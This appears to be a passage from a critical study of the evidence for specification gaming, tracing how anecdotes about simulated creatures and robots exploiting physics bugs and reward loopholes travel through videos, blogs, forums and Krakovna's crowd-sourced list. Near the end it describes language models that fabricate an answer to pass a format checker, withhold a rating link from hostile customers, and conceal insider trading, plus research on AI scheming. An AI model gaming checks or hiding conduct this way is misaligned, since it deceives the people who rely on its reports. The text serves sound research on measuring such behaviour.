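In practice, there may be no single rate to estimate, because someone making an entertainment video may change the reward or the body between attempts. Clips can also come from the middle of training. A single run of the soft-robot experiment by Cheney and colleagues produces tens of thousands of robots that could be filmed, although most of them are very similar to their relatives. Viewers then select again when they choose which clips to share. Researchers could remove much of the problem with one sentence in the video's description giving the number of runs, how many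 showed the gait and how they chose the one shown.

### The creature that left the room

For some cases, the only record is a video. In 2015 Jesús Higueras posted a clip called "Genetic Algorithm Physics Exploiting". According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, he wanted a creature that would stick to the ceiling for as long as possible, and he scored each one on its average height during the run. The creature instead exploited a bug in the physics engine and snapped out of bounds. The entry gives the same YouTube address for the video, the original source and the place where the list's compilers learned of it. It also credits Higueras with the tip, so the description may well be his own.

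This short account is more informative than many because it gives both the method and the score, and the score helps explain why leaving the room scored so well. If the ceiling is 5 metres up and a run lasts ten seconds, a creature that clings to the ceiling throughout has an average height of 5 metres at most. A creature that spends nine seconds on the floor and the last second 100 metres up averages 10 metres. The case therefore seems to combine a simulator error, which let the creature out, with a reward loophole, since the score had no upper limit. If Higueras had counted any height above the ceiling as 5 metres, escaping would have scored no higher than clinging to the ceiling.

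The entry doesn't identify the engine or the bug. One plausible mechanism is that the creature pressed so far into a thin ceiling that the engine pushed it out on the far side, but this is a guess. The entry also omits how many creatures escaped and whether Higueras kept the code. The case is graded "recorded" while someone can watch the clip. If the video disappeared and nobody had a copy, the entry would remain, but the grade would fall to "testified" if the entry is in Higueras's own words, or to "retold" if it isn't.

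### How long the footage lasts

Many other cases depend on links that their authors don't control. The copy of the master list has 62 entries, of which 28 link to a video or image. It preserves the addresses and descriptions but not the footage. Seventeen of the links go to YouTube, and the other eleven go to various places, including a Dropbox account and a Firebase storage address that holds the clip of a simulated cheetah whose speed overflowed. In three entries, those for Code Bullet, Higueras and a hockey-playing program, the original source is itself a YouTube video.

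Lehman and colleagues cite videos through goo.gl, Google's link-shortening service, which stopped accepting new links in 2019. In July 2024, Google announced that existing links would stop working on 25 August 2025. Shortly before that date, it said it would instead disable only the links that had shown no activity in late 2024. Whether a printed link still leads to its video may therefore depend on whether anyone clicked it in those months.

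A dead short link, such as a goo.gl address, is worse than an ordinary dead link because its arbitrary code doesn't show where it led. A full YouTube address contains the video's identifier, which a reader can look up in a web archive or search for elsewhere. Some of the collection's cases don't depend on a short link alone. For Krčah's somersaulting poles, the master list gives a YouTube address and the collection prints pictures of the fall, so the case would stay at "recorded" even if every link failed.

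Losses like these are common across scholarship. In *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014), Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues examined more than a million web references in articles published between 1997 and 2012. They found that one in five articles in science, technology and medicine had web references whose original content readers could no longer revisit. Among articles that cited web resources, the share was seven in ten. These figures cover both dead links and pages that still open but have changed. Videos can change too. An uploader can rewrite a description or trim the footage, and a link to eight minutes and six seconds may then open on the wrong scene.

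Archived copies of video pages often preserve the text better than the video. A saved page may lack a playable video but still include the title, date and description, which can be enough to establish who posted the clip and what they claimed at the time. If Code Bullet's video vanished, the short animation in the DeepMind post would preserve the sliding figure, but not what he said about the reward, the method or his other attempts. A useful archive would hold the original file, the description, the code, the settings and the seed. Cheney and colleagues deposited much of this material for their soft robots in a public repository, and a hobbyist could do the same for a walker.

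## Blog posts, forum threads and bug reports

A few sentences can supply what a clip leaves out, such as the reward, the learning method and the number of runs. Much of this text appears in practitioners' blogs, social media posts, discussion threads and issue trackers (public lists of bugs and questions about a piece of software). Nobody has to review it before publication, so a reader needs to know who saw the run, whether the code is available and what happens when the writer makes a mistake. The answers tend to depend on where the text was posted.

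| Channel | Who saw the run | Code and version | How mistakes get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner's blog | Usually the writer, but posts also pass on colleagues' stories | Sometimes code, rarely a version | The writer edits the post or adds a dated note |
| Social media post | The writer, or someone sharing another person's clip | Rarely either | Replies, which people who see a copy will miss |
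| Discussion thread | Often nobody in the thread | Links to other sources | Replies below the claim, which may itself stay unchanged |
| Issue tracker | Usually the person reporting the fault | Usually the task, often its version | Maintainers reply or change the software |

These are only tendencies. A blogger can describe his own experiment in one paragraph and a rumour in the next.

### Irpan's upside-down cheetah

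Alex Irpan was working on robotics at Google when he wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), a long and widely read critique of his own field. He drew on his own experiments, published papers and conversations with other researchers, and usually made clear which of these each claim came from.

Irpan's main locomotion story is about HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only within a vertical plane and is rewarded for its velocity. In his clip, a robot trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Normalized Advantage Function travels on its back. He comments that this "definitely isn't what I wanted the robot to do", which implies that he trained it himself.

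Irpan calls his explanation "my best guess". Early in training, the policy moved at random and got more reward for falling forward than for standing still, so it began to fall forward every time. It then learned that one burst of force produced a backflip, which got slightly more reward, and it began to backflip consistently too. Once it was on its back, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running.

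On this account the gait is a poor local optimum rather than an exploit, because an ordinary run would have scored higher under the same reward. Irpan makes the same distinction, calling reward hacking "the exception" and bad local optima the much more common problem. Anyone who cites his cheetah as an example of a badly written reward is contradicting him.

Irpan's guess is plausible, but he doesn't report testing it. Saved copies of the policy from different stages of training would show whether the backflips came first. Software bugs may also have contributed. Irpan recalls that because of several bugs, he needed six weeks to reproduce the published results for this algorithm, instead of the two or three he expected. He doesn't say whether he filmed the cheetah before or after he fixed them.

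He also doesn't say how many cheetahs ended up on their backs. He does give a count for a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum, where three of ten runs failed although only the random seed differed. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. The cheetah case counts as "recorded" because the post has a clip and a first-hand account but no code for the run.

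### Stories from Irpan's colleagues

Irpan also passes on three anecdotes from other researchers. He calls them "secondhand accounts" and says he hasn't "seen videos of any of these behaviors". In one, a hand threw a hammer at a nail, and in another, an arm knocked over a table. The third is the closest to locomotion. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended if the agent left the permitted area. The agent learned to leave immediately, because a quick exit scored zero and staying usually led to a negative score.

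Irpan presents this as a badly defined reward, but it could also be a local optimum. Suppose that each step in the room costs 1 point on average, that an episode lasts 50 steps, and that the half-trained agent finds a goal worth 100 points in one episode out of ten. Staying in the room then earns

−50 + 0.1 × 100 = −40,

so leaving for a score of zero looks much better. But a skilled agent that reached the goal in 20 steps would earn 80. With these invented numbers, the reward already favours the intended behaviour, and the agent gives up before discovering it. If the goal were worth only 10 points, even the skilled agent would score −10, and leaving would be the best policy available. The anecdote doesn't include the numbers needed to tell these situations apart.

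Irpan defends the stories by writing that none of them sounds implausible to him. His experience gives that judgment some weight, but plausibility is weak evidence for any particular story, because researchers would repeat an invented or garbled one only if it also sounded plausible.

In June 2018 Irpan added a note asking anyone who used an example from the post to cite the paper it came from. Readers can do that for the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of lifting it, which he took from a 2017 paper, but not for the three anecdotes, because he doesn't name the researchers or cite any paper. The anecdotes are graded "retold" unless a first-hand account turns up.

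### Ha's Minitaur and its ball

A blog post can contain much more technical detail than this. In *Evolving Stable Strategies*, Ha (2017) described training a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics also builds as a physical machine. The simulation ran in pybullet, a freely available physics package. Erwin Coumans, who wrote the simulated tasks, had tried putting a duck on the robot's back, and the robot failed if the duck fell off. Balancing the duck was meant to teach the robot a steadier gait, which might also work on the physical machine.

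Ha found the duck too easy because its flat base kept it in place, so he replaced it with a ball. He trained the policy with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each generation of policies from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The trained robot let the ball slide into "a hole made for its legs" and carried it across the floor that way.

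This is a reward loophole. The ball stayed off the ground and the robot moved forward. A physical robot with the same hole could do this too. Ha blames a design flaw in the environment and doesn't mention faulty physics.

Ha then made the ball smaller, and CMA-ES found a policy that walked and balanced the ball properly. He doesn't explain why this worked, and it seems odd, since a smaller ball should slip into a hole more easily. Perhaps the ball fell right through and hit the floor, so the hole could no longer hold it. Ha describes the successful policy as stochastic, meaning that it acted partly at random, but doesn't say whether the cheating policy was too. If it wasn't, he changed two things at once, and the smaller ball may not fully explain the improvement.

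Part of Ha's method could have encouraged the exploit, because averaging over many attempts favours reliable policies. For a two-legged walker on random terrain, he scored each policy on its average over 16 attempts, so that a weak policy couldn't succeed by drawing one easy course. He doesn't say whether he did the same for the ball, but suppose he did. Suppose also that a policy that balances the ball properly scores 10 points in half its attempts and nothing when the ball falls, while one that traps the ball moves more slowly but always scores 8. In a single attempt, the balancing policy has a 50 per cent chance of scoring higher. Over 16 attempts, it needs at least 13 successes to have the higher average, and the chance of that is only 1 per cent.

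Ha released his training program, estool, and writes that its repository includes the task with the ball. He gives the full training commands for a simulated car and a four-legged "ant", but not for the Minitaur with its ball, and he gives no seed or pybullet version. The public task may also contain the smaller ball, and anyone rerunning it would then have to guess the original size. The case is therefore "recorded", based on his account and an animation of the robot. It could become "rerunnable" if someone identified the right version and settings.

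Someone who tried this would do better to start from Ha's post than from a summary, because the master list and Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* both place the ball in a "leg joint". That might lead a reader to look at the wrong part of the model.

Ha wrote in the post that, as far as he knew, his was the only solution to the random-terrain task as of October 2017, and he asked readers to tell him if they solved it with another algorithm. In January 2018 he added an update crediting a programmer called dgriff777 with a solution that used a reinforcement learning method. He left the original claim and its date in place, so readers can see both the claim and the correction.

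### The walker with long legs

A second case from Ha appears in *Specification Gaming Examples* under the title "Long legs". According to the entry, a reinforcement learning agent that could modify its own body grew extremely long legs and reached the goal by falling forward. The entry cites Ha's 2018 paper *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*.

The loophole is the same as the one that Karl Sims's falling creatures used, and some mechanics explain why height is so attractive. Treat the body as a stiff, uniform pole whose foot doesn't slip, and let it start at a lean of about six degrees. The time it takes to hit the ground is roughly

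3.5 × √(2 × height ÷ (3 × 9.8)) seconds.

A pole 1 metre tall falls in 0.9 seconds and its tip lands 1 metre ahead, an average forward speed of 1.1 metres per second, which is slower than normal human walking speed. A 10-metre pole takes 2.9 seconds and its tip lands 10 metres ahead, an average of 3.5 metres per second. The distance grows in proportion to the height, but the time grows only with the square root of the height. A taller body therefore always has a higher average speed, and it can reach a close enough goal by falling, without taking a step.

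Ha's walker suggests that a reinforcement learner can find the same loophole as Sims's evolutionary algorithm once its body is adjustable, but readers can't tell from "RL agent" in a one-line summary of his work which algorithm he used. In his 2017 post, Ha applied evolutionary algorithms to what he called reinforcement learning problems.

The entry has no clip and doesn't identify the simulated task or any code. It cites the researcher's own paper, so the case is at least "testified". Anyone using the case as evidence should take the method and the limits on leg length from the paper.

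### A vacuum cleaner on social media

Social media posts are much shorter and usually leave out most details of the experiment. The master list quotes one from the account Custard Smingleigh, whose owner had connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged contact with the bumper sensors. According to the post, "It learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back."

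The proposed cause makes sense. The machine was physical, so there was no physics engine to exploit, and its sensors could not detect a collision at the rear. The reward must also have counted speed in either direction, because a reward for forward speed alone would have penalised reversing. But the post doesn't name the learning algorithm or say how long training took, and it includes no code or footage, so a reader can't tell whether the experiment was real or a joke. The grade is "testified".

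The master list doesn't date the post, but the post's number, 1060325665671692288, encodes the time it was made. Dividing the number by 2²² gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010, which puts the post just after midnight Universal Time on 8 November 2018. This method works even for a deleted post, as long as someone kept the address, and can help establish which of two versions of a story came first.

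The list's compilers found the Roomba story through a Tumblr blog, not the original post. Readers of such a copy won't see any replies that asked for the code or disputed the cause. Some posts have more support. For example, the master list pairs Nathan Lambert's post about a simulated cheetah with a research paper.

### The arm that moved the table

People who report a fault in an issue tracker usually want someone to fix it, so they have a reason to be exact. On GitHub, each report gets a number, a date and a page where the maintainers can reply. A user called Ejafa opened report 3264 on 6 April 2024 in OpenAI's *Issues*, the tracker for its Gym library of reinforcement learning tasks. The title alone identifies the task and version (pusher-v4) and the alleged fault (an object that doesn't collide with the "fork"), so an outsider can load that version and check for the fault.

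The best-known exploit from this tracker is reported in issue 920, credited in the master list to a user named Chopra in 2018. In FetchPush-v0, a simulated robot arm is supposed to push a block to a target position on a table. The arm instead moved the block by moving the table.

The task's scoring helps explain why this worked. According to Farama's documentation of the current version, the block counts as having reached its target when it is within 5 centimetres. An optional alternative reward depends on the distance between block and target. Neither depends on how the block got there. If the original version used the same test and the target was 15 centimetres away, shifting the table and block together 10 centimetres towards the target would have been enough.

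The learning method may have helped too. According to the master list, the arm learned with hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts by treating the place where the block ended up as the target. If the arm accidentally bumps the table and the block moves 8 centimetres, the algorithm can record the bump as a successful way to move the block that far. The arm could have learned to use the table from such accidents.

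This is a loophole rather than a simulator error if the test is whether a real machine could do it, because a real arm could also shove a table that wasn't bolted down. Anchoring the simulated table would close the loophole without changing the physics engine's calculations.

FetchPush has since reached version 3, so a table that stays still there wouldn't show that Chopra was wrong about version 0. The master list gives the task, its version and the learning method, but no clip, training settings or seed. Chopra's report therefore gets the grade "testified", although an outsider trying to reproduce it has a much better starting point than with the Roomba.

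The exact description also helps readers tell similar stories apart. The table in Irpan's anecdote was also loose, but the arm was supposed to reach a point above the table, and the programmer had defined that point relative to the table. The arm slammed the table, the table fell over, and the target happened to land next to the arm. In Chopra's case the block moved towards the target, whereas in Irpan's the target moved towards the arm. Someone working from memory could easily merge the two stories and attribute the result to the GitHub issue.

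A report about a walker could be just as precise. If a user found that a *Walker2D* policy slides at 6 metres per second, they could list the task version, physics engine release and seed, attach the trained policy, and rerun it with the time step cut from 0.002 to 0.001 seconds. The policy should still act every 0.008 seconds, so the engine would compute eight steps between actions instead of four. If the speed dropped to 1 metre per second, the coarse time step would probably be the cause. A maintainer could repeat the test in minutes and post the result on the same page.

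Issue trackers are a poor guide to how often exploit gaits occur. People report faults that get in their way, and a researcher whose walker earns a record score by sliding may not see a fault. Reports may also go unanswered by anyone able to fix the problem if users file them in the old tracker for Gym, since the Farama Foundation now maintains its successor, Gymnasium.

### Threads, corrections and a vibrating soccer robot

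People in a discussion thread have often seen none of the runs they discuss, but they can check one another's sources. This worked well in *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a thread Stuart Armstrong began on the forum LessWrong in 2015. One of its examples came from the video game Elite Dangerous, whose computer-controlled ships had supposedly designed devastating new weapons.

A commenter looked into this and concluded that the ships hadn't learned anything. A game of this kind would be unlikely to use reinforcement learning, since its makers want opponents that are fun to fight and can simply give them an advantage. The company's statement and the news coverage contained no claim that the ships had learned to exploit the bug. Players described the weapons as random and fairly rare, but a learner that had discovered the bug would presumably have used it all the time. The commenter also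 found a post in which one of the game's programmers explained what had gone wrong in his code.

This refutation is thorough, but it appears far below the claim. Armstrong replaced broken links when other readers pointed them out, yet he left the story in his opening post without a warning. The master list also includes the story and credits Armstrong's thread. Its entry quotes the company's explanation that a networking problem had merged the weapons, but still opens by describing an AI that crafted them. Readers who see only the top of a thread, or a copy of it, can miss the most reliable part.

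Other commenters asked for the source of a famous story about a neural network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. One traced it to a video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky but was unsure whether it began with him. Gwern Branwen later investigated the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. Scepticism in a thread can therefore be a useful lead even when nobody there finds the answer.

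The same thread contains a locomotion story that nobody challenged. David Andre and Astro Teller were training a soccer robot and rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession is important in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Armstrong's post cites a personal communication to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, meaning that Andre or Teller told Russell about it.

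The master list cites a 1999 paper that Russell wrote with Andrew Ng and Daishi Harada, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, which looks like a much more solid source. The paper only retells an earlier account, but the list's entry mentions neither Andre and Teller nor the personal communication, so a reader would naturally assume that Ng, Harada and Russell had trained the robot and reported the result.

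The paper is about rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and the soccer story illustrates the problem. Suppose a player gets 1 point for every touch and can touch the ball ten times a second. Vibrating earns 600 points a minute, which could easily outweigh a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that a designer can avoid this by giving every situation a value and rewarding only changes in that value. Ignoring any discount for delay, a player who gains 1 point by reaching the ball loses 1 point by moving away, so going back and forth earns nothing. This mathematical result doesn't depend on whether a robot ever vibrated, so it isn't evidence for the anecdote, although the anecdote looks better established when it appears alongside the result.

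Andre and Teller described their soccer work in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, which presents a team of eleven simulated players for the 1998 RoboCup competition. They used genetic programming, an evolutionary method that breeds computer programs, and they don't report any vibrating. If the anecdote comes from this project, the "robot" was a player in a simulated match and the learning method was evolutionary. But nothing in the paper links the project to the anecdote, which may come from another experiment.

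The scoring in the paper would have discouraged vibration. A player got credit for a kick only if the ball rolled a minimum distance, just beyond the player's reach, so tapping a ball that stayed close earned nothing. Kicking also affected the total score by no more than 0.01, while each goal was worth 1 point. Andre and Teller designed the whole score so that each achievement outweighed all the lesser ones combined. They may have learned to do this from a robot that vibrated, but they don't say so. Without an account from either of them, the case is graded "retold", no matter how often other researchers cite the 1999 paper for it.

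## Crowd-sourced lists of specification gaming

Many readers come across these stories in the master list, a public spreadsheet with one case per row, and never open the blogs, threads and papers behind it. Krakovna (2018) announced the list on 2 April 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged several people's existing lists into what she hoped would be a comprehensive and up-to-date resource for AI safety research. She also set up an online form where anyone could submit a case.

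### How the list grew

Krakovna drew on lists by Alex Irpan, Catherine Olsson and Gwern Branwen, and on the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Branwen keeps his list on the same web page as his investigation of the tank legend. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public copy of Krakovna's list, 25 of the 62 rows credit at least one of these four sources. Twelve credit the Lehman collection and ten credit Branwen.

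The list started with 30 examples. People had added 20 more through the form by the time Krakovna wrote a review of it, and Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 in April 2020. Later, AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* and Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) both put the total at over 70. Nobody appears to have published a more recent total, so the size of the list in 2026 is uncertain. People still use it, with forum posts linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* up to July 2026.

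On these figures, the list doubled in its first two years and then grew by only about ten in the next three. The total depends on how many people look for cases and submit them, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that exploits became rarer. One burst of attention brought in a number of new submissions.

Krakovna writes in her review that she put the cases into a common format, clarified or shortened some of the summaries, and decided whether each case fitted the definition of specification gaming or was merely surprising. She estimated that this took her about ten hours. That is an average of 12 minutes for each of the 50 examples she had by then, which is enough time to skim a source and edit a sentence but not to rerun an experiment. Krakovna doesn't claim to have rerun anything, and she credits the earlier compilers and the people who used the form with finding and summarising the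 cases. The spreadsheet has no column for recording whether a case was rerun. Some experimenters may have repeated their own runs, but there is no sign that anyone reran a case as a condition of listing it.

Krakovna seems to have filtered for relevance fairly well. The announcement limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". The public copy has no row for Irpan's upside-down cheetah, which he blamed on a local optimum, or for the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows, which Lehman and colleagues classed as a valid solution. Krakovna drew on both sources, so she had probably seen these cases and left them out on purpose.

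Filtering for relevance doesn't remove false stories, however. The story of the Elite Dangerous ships passed the filter, although no AI in it had learned anything. Descriptions rarely mention doubts about a case. One that does describes an agent exploiting a flaw in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to make a key reappear, but includes a note that this may be an intentional feature, with a link to a discussion.

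### Twelve rows about odd movement

The newest source in the public copy dates from 2021. If Krakovna removed nothing, the list had gained at least nine more rows by 2023, and some of these may be about walkers. The figures below apply only to the copy.

Twelve of the list's 62 rows describe a simulated body that moves in an odd way. Rows where only the body's route or its effect on an object is odd don't count. This rule excludes the Roomba, which was a physical machine, and a bicycle that rode in circles, since only its route was strange. The rule is harder to apply to video games. The wall-climbing robots in NERO count because they evolved a wiggle, but Sonic the Hedgehog, who slipped through walls, and a team of hide-and-seek players who surfed on boxes do not. Including those two rows and the vibrating soccer robot, whose row doesn't say whether it was simulated, would raise the count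 to fifteen.

Most of the sources these rows cite have come up already. Three rows cite Karl Sims's 1994 paper on his virtual creatures. The Half Cheetah row cites a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues on model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a predictive model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. The row on running gaits cites a 2018 paper by Kidziński and colleagues about Learning to Run, a challenge to make a simulated skeleton with muscles run.

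| Row | Learning method, in the row's words | Original source | Credited source | Evidence linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | "genetic algorithm" | Higueras's video, 2015 | Higueras | Video |
| Clapping | "evolved" (titles only) | Sims, 1994 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | Paper |
| Falling | "bred for speed" | Sims, 1994 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | Paper and video |
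| Floor collisions | "evolved", "evolving" (titles only) | Cheney and colleagues, 2013 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | Paper and still image |
| Pole vaulting | "bred for jumping" | Krčah, 2008 | Lehman and colleagues; Janelle Shane | Paper and video |
| Self-intersection | "evolved" (row title only) | Code Bullet's video, 2019 | Peter Cherepanov | Video |
| Twitching | "evolved" (titles only) | Sims, 1994 | Lehman and colleagues | Paper |
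| Half Cheetah spinning | "model-based RL algorithm" | Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | Nathan Lambert | Paper and video |
| Long legs | "RL agent" | Ha, 2018 | Rohin Shah | Paper |
| Minitaur | "evolved agent" | Ha's blog post, 2017 | Gwern Branwen; Catherine Olsson | Blog post and animation |
| Running gaits | "reinforcement learning" (source title only) | Kidziński and colleagues, 2018 | Talks at the NIPS conference, 2017 | Paper and video |
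| Walking up walls | "evolved" | Stanley and colleagues, 2005 | Lehman and colleagues | Paper |

Going by the wording of the rows, only three of the twelve cases come from reinforcement learning, and one of those is identifiable only from the title of the paper it cites. The other nine come from evolution, although the only evidence for Code Bullet's figure is the word "evolved" in the row's title. Citing the list as a catalogue of reinforcement learning failures therefore mislabels most of its walkers.

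Eight of the twelve rows link to a clip or picture, compared with 20 of the other 50. Odd movement is easy to film and fun to watch, which may help explain how these cases reached the list. Krakovna names fun as one reason for the list's popularity, and the description of the spinning cheetah ends with "visual hilarity". People would have been less likely to notice a gait that gained a few per cent in speed through a slight, dull-looking cheat.

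The twelve rows are not all independent, because they come from only nine experimenters or teams. Sims is behind three of them. David Ha is behind two, but the authors column lists him as "Ha" in one and as "Otoro", the name of his blog, in the other, so a reader could easily take him for two people. Two of the rows, falling and long legs, also describe the same loophole.

Six rows give the simulated physics as the cause (ceiling, clapping, floor collisions, self-intersection, twitching and the spinning cheetah). Four describe a gap in the objective (falling, pole vaulting, long legs and the Minitaur). The row on the NERO wall-walkers omits the bug that Lehman and colleagues report as the cause.

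The running gaits are the hardest to classify. According to the row, a simulated body learned "hopping, pigeon jumps, diving" to increase its reward. If an ordinary run would have scored higher, these gaits were local optima and shouldn't be on a list of clear hacks. The row doesn't include scores, so a reader would have to look up what the winning entries did and whether the odd gaits beat them.

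### What the source columns record

The spreadsheet has eight columns: title, description, clip, authors, "Original source" and its link, and "Source / Credit" and its link. Most retellings keep only one of the two sources. Listing both is a strength because it separates the experiment from the place where the compilers heard about it.

For some rows, such as the one citing Ha's blog post, the original source contains the first account of the exploit. For others, it is only a paper about the experiment in which the exploit is supposed to have happened. With Cheney's soft robots, for instance, the exploit appears only in the Lehman collection, which the row lists under "Source / Credit". For the six rows that credit this collection, it is therefore better to open the credited source first. For the soccer robot, neither column leads directly to the experimenters.

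The authors column has a similar problem, because it sometimes names the person who did the work and sometimes the person who described it. Two rows concern Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a war game with fleets of defenceless ships. Both link to the same article, *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*, but one row gives its author as "Johnson, 1984" and the other as "Lenat, 1983". Johnson wrote the article, and Douglas Lenat created the program. A reader who sees only "Lenat, 1983" will expect a first-hand report.

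The credit column can name someone who saw the behavior first-hand or someone who only read about it. Jesús Higueras sent in his own video, while Rohin Shah is credited for long-legged walkers that Ha trained. The row for the spinning cheetah credits Nathan Lambert but shortens the paper's author list to "Zhang et al", so a reader can't tell whether he worked on the paper or only posted the clip. Four rows credit the writer Janelle Shane alongside Lehman and colleagues but link only to the collection, so her part in passing on the stories is unclear. Four other rows in the copy credit an anonymous submission, and eight have no credit.

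None of the eight columns covers the learning algorithm, the reward formula, the software version or the number of runs. Some descriptions include one of these details, but submissions don't have to. Readers would have learned a good deal from even a yes-or-no column headed "Did the submitter see the run?", which contributors could have filled in within seconds.

### Whether fifty loopholes show that patching fails

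When Krakovna presents a single example, people often respond that the designer could just close that loophole. Her main argument for the list is that, in her experience, 50 examples make it easier to see why this approach doesn't scale. She argues that 50 loopholes are much less obvious in hindsight than any one of them can seem.

How well this works depends on how the loopholes are distributed. Suppose that a designer foresees and closes each loophole with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. If a task has five loopholes, the chance of closing them all is

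0.9⁵ = 0.59,

and if it has 50, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. Patching in advance is hopeless in a task like that. But the examples on the list come from nearly as many tasks as there are rows. They show that many designers missed something, which is evidence that foresight is unreliable. They don't show that any one task has more than a few loopholes, and where there is only one, a designer can fix it and move on, as the developers of NERO apparently did.

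Cases where fixing one exploit led to another would support Krakovna's conclusion more directly. Krčah's jumpers are an example, since the somersaulting poles appeared only after he changed the score to rule out towers. The row on pole vaulting leaves out the towers, so the list records only one of the two loopholes.

The row called "Playing dumb" records the whole sequence of exploit, patch and new exploit. A researcher wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms copied themselves, so he measured every mutant in an isolated test and deleted those that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly when given the test's inputs and quickly everywhere else. He then randomised the inputs. The next organisms to evolve only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so they passed the test some of the time. A few rows like this would make a stronger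 case against patching than 50 unrelated ones, but listing one loophole per row makes such sequences easy to lose.

### Existence and frequency

One reader praised the list for a different reason. This reader used to make up examples during conversations about AI risk, unsure whether any were real, and now had a stock of cases that "had actually happened". That is too trusting, given the soccer robot and the Elite Dangerous ships, but it is a modest use of the list, since the reader only wants to show that such things can occur.

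Showing that specification gaming is common takes more than a count of examples. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "these behaviours are common", and in the same sentence cited their count of around 60 as support. But how common a behaviour is depends on the number of attempts, and nobody knows how many training runs the listed examples were drawn from.

Hadshar calls the evidence for specification gaming strong and points to the "over 70 examples", but she concludes only that AI systems will be subject to the problem "to some degree". She writes that most of the clear cases come from toy environments and that it remains unclear whether the problem will ever be serious enough to threaten humanity. Her evidence is also less varied than it looks, because her database draws heavily on Krakovna's list and Krakovna was one of the six researchers she interviewed. According to AI Impacts'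 summary of that interview, Krakovna also rates the evidence as strong and mentions the same 70 examples. Krakovna bases her view of AI risk about 40 per cent on empirical examples and 60 per cent on conceptual arguments. Much of the evidence in the list, the database, the review and the interview comes from one spreadsheet, so they are not four independent sources.

The best-developed criticism of this kind of evidence comes from a related debate over claims that AI systems are "scheming", meaning that they covertly pursue goals their makers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. In one famous story, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But researchers noted down the most impressive moments without asking how often such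 pairs of signs would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that reports of striking examples also state how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. They don't discuss the master list, and they accept that specification gaming happens, citing the DeepMind post for it, but their point about counting also applies to the list. For example, the list's nine evolutionary rows and three reinforcement learning rows reflect how the examples were collected, and don't show that evolution is three times as prone to exploit gaits. Six of the nine come from Lehman and colleagues, who had asked only researchers in digital evolution. Without those six, each field has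 three rows.

The usual reply is that a claim of existence doesn't need a rate. Summerfield and colleagues quote it from a paper about a language model that concealed insider trading in a simulated company, whose authors treat their single example as "an existence proof". For exploit gaits the reply is largely right. One true case is enough to show that a training process can find a loophole its designer missed. Suppose that each of the nine experimenters or teams behind the locomotion rows had an even chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all nine were wrong would be

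0.5⁹ = 0.002.

The true figure is higher because several of the stories passed through the same collection and could share errors. Still, it is implausible that all of them are false, whether through bad luck or bad faith.

Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single observation may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be a cheat or may have made one mistake, and only a pattern of calls can settle which. This objection has less force against a simulated walker, because a trained policy is a fixed set of numbers. Anyone who has the policy and the simulator can test whether the exploit works by starting the walker from a thousand slightly different poses and checking whether it slides every time. Finding out how often training produces the slide requires repeating the training.

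An existence claim also covers only the kind of system its examples come from. Simulated creatures that gain energy from a faulty floor show that optimisation can exploit a simulator, but showing that a deployed system will exploit a flawed objective takes a case from deployment. Hadshar offers one, a healthcare screening system that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than White patients who had fewer chronic illnesses.

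### A suite that counts attempts

Researchers can measure how often an exploit occurs by building settings that allow it and counting how often agents use it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this for language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They published code for eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users wouldn't want, and tested seven leading models in them.

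In one setting, a model has to complete several tasks stored as text files and save its answers, but one of the files is empty. According to the prompt, a program will loosely check that every task has an answer in the right format. A run counts as an exploit if the model invents an answer for the empty file, passes the check and leaves no note that the task was missing.

Another setting includes a control. The model works as a customer service agent and has instructions to share a link where customers can rate it. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and others are belligerent. The exploit rate is

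share of belligerent customers who don't get the link − share of friendly customers who don't get it,

with negative results counted as zero. If a model forgets the link with 10 per cent of friendly customers and withholds it from 30 per cent of belligerent ones, its rate is 20 per cent. A merely forgetful model, which leaves out the link equally often for both groups, scores zero. The master list has nothing that could separate carelessness from exploitation in this way.

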